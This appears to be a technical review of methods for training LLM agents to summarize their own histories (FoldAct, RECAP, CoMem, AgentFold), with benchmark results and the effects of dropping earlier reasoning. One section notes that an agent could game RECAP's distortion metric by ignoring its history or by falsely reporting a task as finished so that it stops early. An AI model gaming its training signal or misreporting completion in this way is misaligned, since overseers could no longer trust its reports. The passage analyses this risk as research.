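CompactionRL beat SUPO by 4.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench, but Li and colleagues built the version of SUPO used in the comparison themselves. They had more reason to tune their own method, and Lu and colleagues had developed SUPO for search and function calls, not for repairing software. The two methods did use similar resources, with 442 million generated tokens for CompactionRL and 448 million for SUPO. Avoiding groups therefore seems to have saved few resources. CompactionRL still made about eight attempts at each prompt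 over the course of training, and it finished in 23 hours instead of 25.

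## Should an agent be trained to act as it would with its full history?

The final reward carries little information about any single summary, so several research groups have looked for a signal that arrives sooner. They start from the idea that a good summary leaves the agent's next actions as they would have been with the full history:

π(· | c) ≈ π(· | h)

The trainer usually still has the full history h, so it can check soon after a compaction whether the agent acts as it would with h. Suppose the agent in the invoice example would look at the payroll job at turn 43 if it could still read the comment from turn 7. A summary without the comment makes that action less likely, and the trainer can detect the loss at that turn by comparing the action's probability under the summary with its probability under h. With the final reward alone, the trainer might need a hundred runs to notice the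 loss.

### A summary as a sufficient statistic

In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a shortened form of the data that loses nothing relevant to a given question. To estimate the bias of a coin from 100 tosses, the number of heads is enough, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. *FOCUS* (2026), a compression method for agents, applies this idea to the whole future course of a task. If Z is the compressed record, H the full history, g the goal and τ everything that happens from then on, the ideal is

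P(τ | Z, g) ≈ P(τ | H, g)

The full history meets this condition trivially, so the condition is only interesting together with a limit on length.

How much a summary must preserve also depends on its purpose. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki et al., 2026) describes a standard scale. The strictest kind of summary preserves everything needed to predict rewards and the environment's responses. A looser kind preserves only the value of each action, and the loosest preserves only the action a given policy would choose. Matching an agent's behavior requires only the loosest kind. If the agent would have ignored the payroll comment, a summary can drop it without changing any action, even though a better agent would have used it.

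In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a summarizer to preserve the content of the history. They hide random parts of the original history and reward the summarizer when a second, fixed model can reconstruct the hidden parts from the summary. A penalty on length keeps the summaries short. This training doesn't depend on any particular agent or task, but it rewards the summarizer for keeping facts the agent won't need later.

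Whatever the aim of training, the harness has to finalize the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need. *Context Compaction Theory* derives a limit on how short the summary can be. It considers one person who has the history and another who has a question about it, where the first can send the second a single message. The paper proves that the shortest summary that can answer a set of possible questions is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets the second person answer them, so known results about messages apply to summaries. For example, if the question may concern any one of 10,000 independent yes-or-no facts, a standard result shows that the summary needs about 5,300 bits for an error rate of 10%.

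A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry 17 bits, so in principle 5,300 bits fit into about 300 tokens. Readable summaries are far less dense. In a case study, the researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was among them. The answers afterward were close to random guesses, and far worse than those of a simple data structure of the same size. An agent's future needs are usually more predictable than in this test, but a summary that preserves every possible later action is not feasible.

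### FoldAct and the feedback loop

Shao and colleagues use full-history behavior to stabilize training. They are concerned about the shift in contexts described earlier, which arises when a policy writes its own summaries. When a poor summary omits a fact, the reward falls, and the policy learns from contexts that its poor summaries produced. Its next summaries may be even worse. They call this "self-conditioning" and argue that it can make training collapse. They also object that summary tokens get only a small share of the gradient because they are a small share of all tokens.

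The FoldAct method computes one PPO loss for summary tokens and another for action tokens, each with its own advantage, and adds them. A summary gets −0.2 if the agent wrote it before it had any information to summarize, and +0.2 if the agent used it and the task succeeded. The bonus doesn't measure what the summary kept, so a summary without the payroll comment still gets it if the agent uses the summary and the tests happen to pass.

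The separate losses also do less than Shao and colleagues suggest to increase the summary tokens' small share of the gradient. In the formulas as printed, the gradient of each loss is initially a plain sum over its tokens, so a summary token still counts as much as any other token, and only its reward has changed. It is doubtful whether summary tokens need more weight at all. When Li and colleagues averaged the loss by segment, which gives summary tokens far more weight, RL barely improved their agent.

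The part of FoldAct that deals with the feedback loop is a consistency loss:

KL( π(· | c) ‖ π(· | h) )

The trainer takes the tokens that the agent wrote from its compacted context c, recomputes their probabilities given the full history h, and penalizes the difference. If this loss reached zero for every summary the policy might write, the agent would act the same way whichever summary it had, so changes in how it summarizes would no longer affect its actions. To save time, FoldAct trains on a random half of the turns in each run.

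A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained without the consistency loss began to produce long, repetitive text after step 50 and collapsed at step 173. With the loss, training stayed stable and outputs averaged about 1,200 to 1,400 tokens. Shao and colleagues don't report repeating either run, and they didn't test whether a simpler restraint, such as a length penalty, would also have prevented the collapse.

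The effect on accuracy was mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, the consistency loss raised the share of exactly correct answers from 26.7% to 29.5%. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known facts, the share fell from 29.2% to 29.0%. Training on half the turns rather than all made little difference, with slightly higher scores on two web-search benchmarks, lower scores on three, and a largest gap of 2.5 points.

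The consistency loss also increased the time per training step nearly tenfold, from about 98 seconds to 934, and raised peak memory from 85 to 406 gigabytes. Shao and colleagues describe FoldAct, which includes this loss, as 5.19 times as fast as full-context training, which took about 4,847 seconds per step and ran out of memory.

### What summaries add to an ordinary problem

In all reinforcement learning, an agent's policy affects what it observes, and the policy gradient accounts for this. Jiang and colleagues treat the policy's influence on its later contexts as an ordinary term in their gradient. PPO ignores part of this effect, but it does so for every kind of agent, and this is one reason it limits the size of each update.

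Shao and colleagues put the problem formally by writing that the average probability ratio differs between the contexts of the old policy and those of the new one. If the old policy chose the actions, this can't be right, because in any context

Σₐ π_old(a | c) × π_new(a | c) / π_old(a | c) = Σₐ π_new(a | c) = 1

The average ratio is therefore 1 for any mix of contexts. Bias appears only when the ratio is multiplied by the advantage, and it affects tool calls as well as summaries.

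Still, a summary affects later turns more than other outputs do. An ordinary turn in the invoice run adds 1,200 tokens to a context that may already hold tens of thousands, whereas the first summary replaces 48,000 tokens with 1,600. Suppose an update lowers the probability of the first word of the payroll warning from 0.50 to 0.40. The ratio is 0.8, which is within PPO's usual limits, but the warning is now missing for the next 39 turns in one more run out of ten.

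Errors in summaries are also less likely to be corrected than errors in tool calls. If the agent types a wrong file name, the next result is an error message. If it writes something false in a summary, the harness puts the sentence into the next context as part of the record, and the following summary may repeat it. These differences make a feedback loop more likely with summaries than with tool calls, but collapse isn't inevitable. The agents trained with SUPO and CompactionRL also wrote their own summaries, and they improved without a consistency loss.

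### RECAP's two training signals

In *RECAP*, Jiang and colleagues use the comparison with the earlier context to judge individual summaries. Let m be a summary, c the context built from it, and h the working context just before the compaction. The agent continues from c until the next compaction or the end of the task. For each token that it writes along the way, let x be the text since the compaction. The "behavior distortion" of the summary is

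D(m) = E[ Σ KL( π(· | c, x) ‖ π(· | h, x) ) ]

with the sum over all the tokens the agent writes in that stretch. As in SDCC, the model given h is the teacher, and a stop-gradient holds its probabilities fixed. Training then maximizes the average reward minus λ times the distortion, where λ is a chosen weight.

The gradient of the distortion term has two parts:

∇E[−D(m)] = E[ −D(m) ∇ log π(m | h, summary request) ] + E[ −∇D(m) ]

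One part of the training makes the agent more likely to write summaries that lead it to act much as it would have with the earlier context. The other part changes how the agent acts after reading a summary, without changing the summary.

Before the compaction, the agent in the earlier example would rerun the tests with probability 0.9 and otherwise edit a file. One possible summary mentions the payroll comment and another doesn't.

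| | Summary with the comment | Summary without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rerunning the tests | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probability of editing a file | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Distortion D | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Advantage of the summary, relative to the other one | +0.47 | −0.47 |
| Signal for the action, if the agent reruns the tests | +0.12 | +0.59 |
| Signal for the action, if the agent edits a file | −0.69 | −1.61 |

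Each value in the last two rows is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the earlier probability to the new one. After the poor summary, an edit gets ln(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.61, so the trainer strongly discourages it. These signals push the agent to rerun the tests more often, even when its context contains no reminder to do so. If editing led to a high final reward, the task advantage would push the other way, and λ would set the relative weight of the two.

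Jiang and colleagues estimate the divergence at each token from the log-ratio for the token the agent actually chose, instead of computing it in full. After the poor summary, the estimated distortion is therefore −0.59 if the agent reruns the tests and +1.61 if it edits, which averages to the correct 0.51. The estimate is very noisy for a single decision but steadier over a continuation of thousands of tokens.

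### What RECAP gained

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a 32,000-token limit and up to three compactions per run. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four evaluation runs. GRPO here uses only the final reward.

| Training | Context in training and use | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128K, no compaction | 49.2 | 49.8 |
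| GRPO | 128K, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| None | 32K, compaction | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| GRPO | 32K, compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| GRPO + signal for summaries only | 32K, compaction | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| GRPO + signal for later actions only | 32K, compaction | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| RECAP (both signals) | 32K, compaction | 62.8 | 51.1 |

RECAP scored higher than GRPO with compaction, by 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified, and its agents made fewer tool calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, it came within a point of the agent with a window four times as large. Both RECAP and GRPO trained on the agent's real working contexts, so the gain comes from RECAP's extra signal, not from removing a context mismatch.

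On BrowseComp-Plus, rewarding summaries for low distortion by itself lengthened the average summary from 1,146 to 1,788 tokens and lowered accuracy. The added length is plausible, because copying more of the history is an easy way to keep behavior unchanged. The signal for later actions cut summaries to 468 tokens. With both signals, summaries averaged 709 tokens and accuracy was highest.

The researchers also gave each trained agent 128,000 tokens in total and divided them into windows of different sizes. With eight windows of 16,000 tokens, the agent has to compact far more often than in training. RECAP still scored at least 60% on BrowseComp-Plus in this test and clearly beat both GRPO agents. The agent trained with 128,000 tokens and no compaction did well in a single full-size window but much worse in small ones.

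The SWE-bench Verified gain is less certain than it looks. Four evaluation runs make the scores fairly precise for a given trained agent, but Jiang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and the results for different values of λ suggest that scores could vary by several points from one training run to another. The scores were 51.1, 46.3, 46.5 and 49.8 with λ at 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, compared with 46.8 for GRPO alone. Two of the four values therefore gave no gain, and there is no obvious reason why the middle values should do worse. The researchers chose 0.03 using separate validation tasks, but there it beat 1.0 by only one task in a hundred. On BrowseComp-Plus, all four values beat GRPO, by 1.8 to 4.6 points.

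The published pseudocode divides the signal for each action token by the number of tokens in the continuation. With 5,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, the −1.61 in the example becomes −0.00003, while a typical task advantage is around 1. If the real code does the same, the signal could hardly have halved the length of summaries, and much of the difference between variants would be due to chance. But the pseudocode may simplify what the researchers ran.

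### CoMem: training only the summarizer

In *COMEM*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model to write its summaries. They first record runs in which the agent has its full history. At a given step, the summarizer, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes at most 2,048 tokens about the older turns. The agent then chooses an action from this summary and its last few turns. The summarizer's reward rises with the cosine similarity between this action and the recorded one. Training needs no new attempts at the tasks, because the agent's chosen action is never carried out.

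In use, the summarizer works in the background while the agent continues from the previous summary and a few more raw turns. This made the system 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as one with full histories. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with three agents.

| Agent | Full history | Recent turns only | Untrained summarizer | Summarizer after supervised fine-tuning | Summarizer after RL |
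|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 40.4 | not reported | 29.9 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 57.2 | 46.6 | 42.2 | 47.3 | 51.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 62.7 |

The two larger agents did better with no summary than with one from the untrained model. Training to match full-history actions made the summaries useful, but it recovered only about 40% of the performance Qwen3-Coder-Max lost by dropping its older turns, and about a third for GLM-4.7. With DeepSWE, the compacted agent did as well as the full-history one.

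In one example, the agent found the cause of a bug between steps 12 and 18, and the summary still included the cause at step 74, when the agent wrote the fix. The summaries also seem useful to more than one agent. GLM-4.7 solved 61.9% of tasks with a summarizer trained for Qwen3-Coder-Max and 62.7% with its own.

When the full-history agent would not always choose the same action, the reward wrongly favors summaries that make the agent more predictable. In a simplified version, the reward is 1 if the new action matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. If the full-history agent reruns the tests 90% of the time, a perfectly sufficient summary leaves that probability at 0.9, so the actions match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A summary that makes the agent always rerun the tests gets a higher average reward, because the actions match in 90% of cases.

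CoMem also has a context mismatch. Its summarizer trains on histories that the agent produced with its full history in context, but in use it summarizes the work of an agent that relies on summaries. Such an agent may repeat finished steps or follow up an outdated error, and the summarizer was not trained on histories like these. RECAP avoids this problem by measuring distortion on what the compacted agent did.

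### When the full-history agent is the worse guide

Training an agent to act as it would with its full history makes sense only if it acts better with that history, and in long contexts it may not. On BrowseComp-EN, a set of difficult web searches, Zhang and colleagues found that GLM-4.7 answered 32.0% of questions correctly with CoMem and 28.1% with its full history. They suggest that large amounts of scraped web text distract the agent and that a summary filters this text out. *U-Fold* (2026), a method for compressing conversations between agents and users, often matched or beat an agent with the full history, and its advantage grew as the history got longer.

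Where this happens, penalizing distortion can train the agent to reproduce the distraction. A developer can check for this before training by testing the agent with both full and compacted histories. Before RL, Jiang and colleagues' model scored higher with the full history, by 8.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.0 on SWE-bench Verified. RECAP's objective also includes the final reward, which can override the teacher, at least when λ is small.

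However, the teacher may become a worse guide as training goes on. It is the same model as the agent, and RL trains that model only on contexts within the working limit. The teacher reads a longer context, made up of everything from before the compaction plus everything written since. In the invoice run, this context reaches 100,700 tokens by turn 81, while the agent never acts on more than 64,000.

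One remedy is to train the agent on the final reward both with its full history and with a compacted one. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) did this for written reasoning. Some attempts kept all earlier steps in view, and others kept only summaries. The gap in accuracy between the two gradually disappeared. The problems did not involve tools, and applying the approach to an agent would require a context window large enough to attempt whole tasks without compaction.

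Chittepu and colleagues reject matching the full-history agent's behavior as the standard because many tasks have several good solutions. But they prove that the compacted agent's success rate can't be lower than the full-history agent's by more than the total variation distance between their action probabilities, summed over all steps. If that distance is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. At 0.01 per step, the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

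An agent can act quite differently than it would with its full history and still succeed as often, or more often. Chittepu and colleagues therefore require only that success doesn't fall much. They searched for small programs that update a short record after every step, and tested them with GPT-5.6 Luna in ten kinds of simulated household and science tasks. The records reduced the model's input by up to 71%. Success was 1.7 points higher than with full histories, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3. But the full-history inputs averaged only 260 to 561 tokens per step, and each kind of task needed its own program, so these tests are very different from a coding agent's work. Judging each candidate program by success also brings back the noisy signal that behavioral matching was supposed to replace.

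### Ways to lower the distortion without a better summary

Because RECAP's formula adds up the divergence over a continuation, a shorter continuation has a lower total. A divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 6 over 300 tokens and 60 over 3,000. A summary that falsely reports the work as finished could therefore score well because the agent stops. The pseudocode avoids this by using the average per token, but an average can hide the decision that matters. If the agent skips the payroll check at one token with a divergence of 1.61 and behaves identically at the other 4,999, the average is 0.0003.

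An agent that ignores its history has no distortion, because it acts the same way before and after a compaction whatever the summary contains, but it also has no reason to write good summaries. RECAP's stop-gradient prevents the loss from changing the teacher directly, but the teacher and student share weights, so an update to one can change the other. Shao and colleagues don't mention a stop-gradient for FoldAct. Without one, the loss also pushes the full-history behavior toward the compacted behavior.

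The main protection is the final reward, which falls if ignoring the history makes the agent fail, but this protection is weak on tasks that rarely depend on old details. A trainer can also test the agent with its full history from time to time. If its success there drops along with the distortion, its behavior with the full history is becoming more like its behavior with the compacted one, when the reverse was intended. CoMem doesn't have this problem because its agent never changes.

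### The history still has to fit

All these methods need a longer context during training than the agent has in use. FoldAct compares the agent with its full history, which is presumably why the consistency loss takes so much time and memory. CoMem's reference runs need an agent that can finish the task without compaction. Such comparisons may be impossible for a task that fills ten context windows.

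Jiang and colleagues limit the computation by looking back only one compaction. The teacher's context is the working context before the latest summary, and they report that training takes about as long as with GRPO. But from the second compaction onward, that context contains a summary in place of the original turns, and the distortion measured at later compactions isn't used to train earlier summaries. If the first summary in the invoice run omits the payroll comment, the comparison at turn 42 can penalize the omission. At turn 81, the teacher's context lacks the comment too, so RECAP measures no distortion from the omission.

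## What if the training histories were edited or written by another model?

In RECAP, the teacher is the agent itself with a longer context. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher is often a stronger model whose recorded runs the student learns to imitate. The student learns both to write summaries like the teacher's and to act on the summaries the teacher wrote. In use, it has to act on its own summaries, which are probably worse.

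A habit that was safe for the teacher can then be unsafe for the student. Suppose that in one of five coding tasks, other code depends on the function the agent is about to change. The teacher's summaries include the dependency 95% of the time and the student's 50%. In the teacher's runs, a summary without a warning leaves about a 1% chance of a hidden dependency (0.01 out of 0.81), so the student learns to change the function without checking. When the student's own summary has no warning, the chance is 11% (0.10 out of 0.90), so changing the function without checking breaks other code nine times as often. Testing the student on more of the teacher's runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because those runs also contain the teacher's summaries.

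### AgentFold's borrowed summaries

In *AgentFold*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a web-search agent entirely by imitation. At each step, the agent sees the question, the available tools, a series of summaries of earlier steps, and a full record of the latest step. It then writes its reasoning, an instruction for updating the summaries, a short explanation and a tool call. The update either gives the latest step its own summary or combines it with earlier steps in a single summary. In one search, the agent replaced eleven unsuccessful steps with a single conclusion and tried another direction.

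Ye and colleagues found that even the most advanced models can't reliably produce this format from a prompt alone, so they built a pipeline from open-source models they don't name to write the training runs. The pipeline discards any step in the wrong format and any run with too many errors from the environment. They then fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on the remaining contexts, each paired with one response, without using reinforcement learning.

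The trained agent answered 36.2% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. On the Chinese version, it scored 47.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 49.2%. Its context averaged only about 7,000 tokens after 100 turns. An agent can therefore learn from another model's summaries and still work well from its own. But Ye and colleagues didn't test the agent with the pipeline's summaries or train a version on the agent's own summaries, so the results don't measure how much the change of author lowered its scores.

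The pipeline's filter may make that problem worse. As described, it checks the format and the number of errors, but not whether a summary kept the right facts. It also removes the runs with the most errors, which could have taught the student how to continue after making them.

Small differences in summary quality can matter over a long run. Ye and colleagues calculate that if each rewrite of the whole history has a 1% chance of losing a given detail, the detail has a 36.6% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. For a student that loses it 2% of the time, the chance is only 13%. AgentFold reduces this risk because it can leave an old summary untouched. Its accuracy also kept rising as the researchers raised the limit to 256 turns, so its own summaries seem to remain usable for a long time. But a higher limit mainly gives more chances to runs that would otherwise have stopped without an answer,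 so accuracy could rise even if later steps were much worse than early ones.

Other developers start with a teacher's runs and then add reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues did so with GLM-4.5-Air, and Shao and colleagues used another model's summaries before training with FoldAct. During reinforcement learning, the agent works from its own summaries and can unlearn habits that suited only the teacher's summaries, provided those habits cause enough failures to affect the final reward.

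### How errors compound

Researchers encountered the same problem in video games when studying imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner's mistakes compound, because each one can lead to a situation the expert never encountered and the learner never trained on.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result for a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner acts differently from the expert, averaged over the situations ("states") that the expert encounters. Then

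learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

With T = 50 and ε = 0.001, the learner makes at most 2.5 extra mistakes on average. It can reach this limit. Suppose it makes all its errors at the first step, with probability 0.05, which averages to 0.001 over the 50 steps. If it never recovers, it gets all 50 steps wrong in 5% of runs, or 2.5 steps per run on average.

A bad summary can act like that first error. The invoice run has only two summaries among more than a hundred outputs, so writing them badly barely changes the average error rate. But each summary affects dozens of later actions.

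The limit is lower if ε measures the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches:

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. When the cost is the number of actions that differ from the expert's, u is at most 1 and the limit is 0.05 mistakes, one fiftieth of the earlier figure.

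For a summary, u depends on whether an expert could recover the missing information. If the expert could find the payroll comment again in three turns, u would be about 3 and the limit 0.15. If the summary dropped the only record of a test that fails one time in twenty, the expert might go wrong for the rest of the task. In that case u would be 50 and the limit 2.5 again. Training on the learner's own states therefore gives no better guarantee when a summary loses information that even an expert can't recover.

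Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to train on those states. The learner attempts the task, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and these examples join the training data for the next round. In the invoice run, the student would write the first summary and work from it, and the teacher would supply a better action for each later turn. RECAP's signal for later actions is similar, since the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it token by token through its probabilities.

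### Which assumptions fail for language agents

The bounds count every difference from the expert as an error, even though two summaries can differ in every sentence and be equally useful. A student will almost never reproduce 1,600 tokens word for word, so an ε of 0.001 is unrealistic for an agent that writes long text. Comparing the probabilities of whole summaries doesn't restore the guarantee, because small divergences per token add up over a text this long and the bound becomes uninformative, as with SDCC.

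The theory also adds up a penalty at every step, whereas most agents get one score at the end. If failure carries a total penalty of 1, a learner trained on the expert's states leaves the expert's path in at most Tε = 5% of runs, and each of those runs adds a penalty of at most 1. The limit is then 0.05 for both kinds of training, instead of 2.5 for one and 0.05 for the other. With a single final score, the T² term is therefore no longer a reason to train a compacting agent on its own summaries. The remaining reason is that the agent leaves the teacher's path almost as soon as it writes a summary, and has to act well from there.

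The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases. Copying the teacher may be harder after poor summaries than after good ones. If ε is 0.01 on the learner's own states, the limit rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

Finally, DAgger requires an expert that can supply an action for any state the learner reaches. A live teacher can do this, unlike a fixed set of recorded runs, but it has to act on the same context as the student. If it still has the full history, it may choose to check the payroll job for a reason that isn't in the student's context. If it has only the student's summary, it may also lack the information to choose the right action.

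### Who removes the earlier reasoning

Developers and harnesses also edit histories, often by deleting the reasoning a model wrote before its earlier actions. AgentFold does this at every step, keeping its short explanation but not its full reasoning. It does the same in training, so the deletion causes no mismatch. For general-purpose models, the developer's interface or the chat template (the code that turns a conversation into a single text) determines which reasoning is kept, but a harness can follow a different rule.

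| Model | Reasoning since the latest user message | Reasoning from before it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Kept | Removed |
| MiniMax-M2 | Keep, according to MiniMax | Keep, according to MiniMax |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | Kept if the harness passes it back | Ignored |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Kept if the harness passes it back | Kept by default, if the harness passes it back |

According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the Qwen3 template finds the latest user message that isn't a tool result, keeps all reasoning after it, and removes any earlier reasoning. A Qwen3 agent working on a single request therefore keeps its reasoning through any number of tool calls. If the user adds a remark after turn 30, the template removes the reasoning from all 30 turns at once.

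A harness can trigger this rule by accident. If it sends its summary request as an ordinary user message, the template strips the earlier reasoning just before the model writes the summary. In the invoice run, the summary would be missing the agent's reasons for rejecting the library parser unless the agent had also written them outside its reasoning.

OpenAI has moved toward keeping more of a model's earlier reasoning. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* tells developers to return o3's and o4-mini's reasoning along with tool results, but the API discards older reasoning once the user sends a new message, even if the developer includes it. *Using GPT-5.6* says the API now keeps older reasoning by default and advises developers to turn the feature off when that reasoning is no longer relevant. *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning among the supported features.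 Anthropic also began keeping earlier reasoning by default with Claude Opus 4.5.

Even when a model's developer wants reasoning kept, the interface or the harness may drop it. MiniMax (2025) blames much of the incorrect use of M2 on OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, which doesn't support sending reasoning back. Anthropic's interface does support it, but many harnesses built for that interface still leave the reasoning out. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* attributes many user reports of poor performance to this omission.

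### Fine-tuning on histories without their reasoning

These rules can easily lead a trainer to create a mismatch between training and use. Suppose a Qwen3 conversation has three user messages. In the final text, the template includes reasoning only after the third message. If the trainer uses this text as one sequence and trains on every output in it, the first two parts teach the model to act without reasoning first, although it did reason when it produced them. hr0nix raises this problem in an online forum post, *The correct way of fine-tuning on multi-turn trajectories*, and a reply recommends splitting the conversation into several examples.

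Three sequences are enough here, one per user message. In each, the trainer removes the reasoning from before the latest user message, keeps the reasoning after it, and trains only on the outputs after it. This is the same method as training on one sequence per branch of a compacted run, because a new user message changes the earlier context much as a compaction does.

Splitting the sequences doesn't help if the reasoning is missing from the record. OpenAI shows users only a summary of what o3 and o4-mini write while reasoning. A developer who fine-tunes a student model on such a model's runs gets the actions but not the text that led to them. As with shortened traces, the student has to imitate a step that nothing in its context explains.

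### How much the score falls without earlier reasoning

MiniMax tested M2 with earlier reasoning kept and with it removed. Like BrowseComp, xBench is a search test.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

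The company doesn't give margins of error or the number of runs for this comparison. The difference on SWE-bench Verified is 11 of 500 tasks and could be partly chance, but the drops on τ² and BrowseComp are too large to dismiss as chance. M2 is also an early model in its series, and the effect could be larger or smaller on its successor M2.7, for which *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports a BrowseComp score of 77.8.

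OpenAI reports smaller effects. With o3 and o4-mini, passing reasoning back between tool calls improved SWE-bench results by about 3% with the same prompt and set-up. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, GPT-5's score on Tau-Bench Retail, a customer service test, rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers switched to the newer interface and passed earlier reasoning back. OpenAI calls such gains statistically significant but doesn't give sample sizes.

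### Lost information or unfamiliar input?

Both companies attribute the gains to the content of the reasoning. MiniMax writes that M2 carries forward plans, hypotheses and intermediate conclusions, and OpenAI writes that GPT-5 no longer has to rebuild its plan after each tool call. The pattern in M2's scores partly fits this explanation. A coding agent can recover much of its progress from the files it has edited, while a search agent's conclusions about which leads failed may exist only in its reasoning.

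But the scores could also fall because the input is unlike the training data. A model that always saw its own reasoning between tool calls in training may handle a bare list of calls and results poorly, even if the list contains everything it needs. For example, it might continue the pattern and reason less before its next action. OpenAI says that o3 and o4-mini don't need earlier reasoning in ordinary conversations without tools, because they were trained to produce the best output without it. This suggests that training can affect how well a model copes without its earlier reasoning, but OpenAI is describing a design choice and gives no scores to support it.

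An experiment could separate the two explanations by training the same model twice, with the same tasks and the same amount of computation. One version would keep earlier reasoning throughout training and the other would remove it. The researchers would then test both versions under both rules. Write S for a score, with the rule in training first and the rule in use second. The drop seen when a harness removes reasoning from a model trained to have it is

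S(kept, kept) − S(kept, removed) = [S(kept, kept) − S(removed, removed)] + [S(removed, removed) − S(kept, removed)]

The first bracket compares two models that each work under the conditions they were trained in, so it mainly measures how much the lost reasoning helps. The second compares two models that both work without earlier reasoning, though only one was trained that way, so it measures how much unfamiliar input lowers performance.

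M2's BrowseComp score fell 12.6 points, from 44.0 to 31.4, when its earlier reasoning was deleted. Suppose another version were both trained and tested without that reasoning. If it scored 41, lost information would account for 3 points of the drop and unfamiliar input for 9.6, and the remedy would be to train with the same deletions that harnesses make. If it scored only 33, lost information would account for 11 points, and harnesses would have to keep the reasoning or save its conclusions elsewhere.

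The first bracket may reflect differences in training difficulty as well as in information, because one version may be harder to train. The remaining score, S(removed, kept), would show whether a model can use earlier reasoning that it never had in training. If that score exceeded S(removed, removed), the reasoning would be useful even to a model that hadn't been trained with it.

The researchers could also run a test that needs no training. They could delete the reasoning but copy its conclusions into an ordinary note, which preserves much of the information in an unfamiliar format. They could also keep the usual format but replace each piece of reasoning with a neutral sentence, which removes the information. If the note restored the score, the drop was probably caused by lost information. If the neutral sentences restored it, the drop was probably caused by unfamiliar input. This test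 is less precise, because a note may be easier to use than the original reasoning, and neutral sentences are also unusual.

MiniMax and OpenAI report only the two scores on the left of the equation, for models already trained. Neither describes a second version trained under the opposite rule. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested all four combinations of full and truncated histories, but they removed whole turns, including tool results, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

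## Does an agent trained with one compaction scheme work under another?

A developer who controls both the training and the harness can make the contexts in training match those in use. Once the model is released, other people choose the harness, and each harness has its own compaction trigger, summary prompt and rules about what to keep. Strong models often still work adequately under a compaction scheme they weren't trained on, but some perform much worse, and it's hard to predict which.

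### What developers say about their own models

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction. OpenAI reported that it solved 77.9% of SWE-bench Verified, versus 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, and 58.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, versus 52.8%. OpenAI ran every evaluation with compaction on and gave the new model a higher reasoning setting, so it is unclear how much training with compaction contributed to these gains. The company recommends the model only for coding "in Codex or Codex-like environments".

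*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) describes a similar approach at Cursor, where Composer learns inside the company's own harness. When the context reaches a fixed length, the harness inserts a request for a summary. The model thinks in a scratch space, writes the summary, and continues from it plus saved state such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

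Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with a carefully tuned compaction prompt on hard tasks, with compaction triggered at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. The tuned prompt is thousands of tokens long, and the contexts it produces average more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt is little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. They report that self-summarization cuts the error from compaction by 50% on Cursor's internal benchmark. They don't define this error in words, but if it means the score lost to compaction, an agent that falls from 60% to 50% with the tuned prompt would fall only to 55% with its own summaries.

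The post also doesn't say whether the trained Composer was the agent in both conditions. If it was, the tuned prompt was a compaction scheme it wasn't trained on, and part of the improvement may come from Composer's familiarity with its own format rather than from better summaries.

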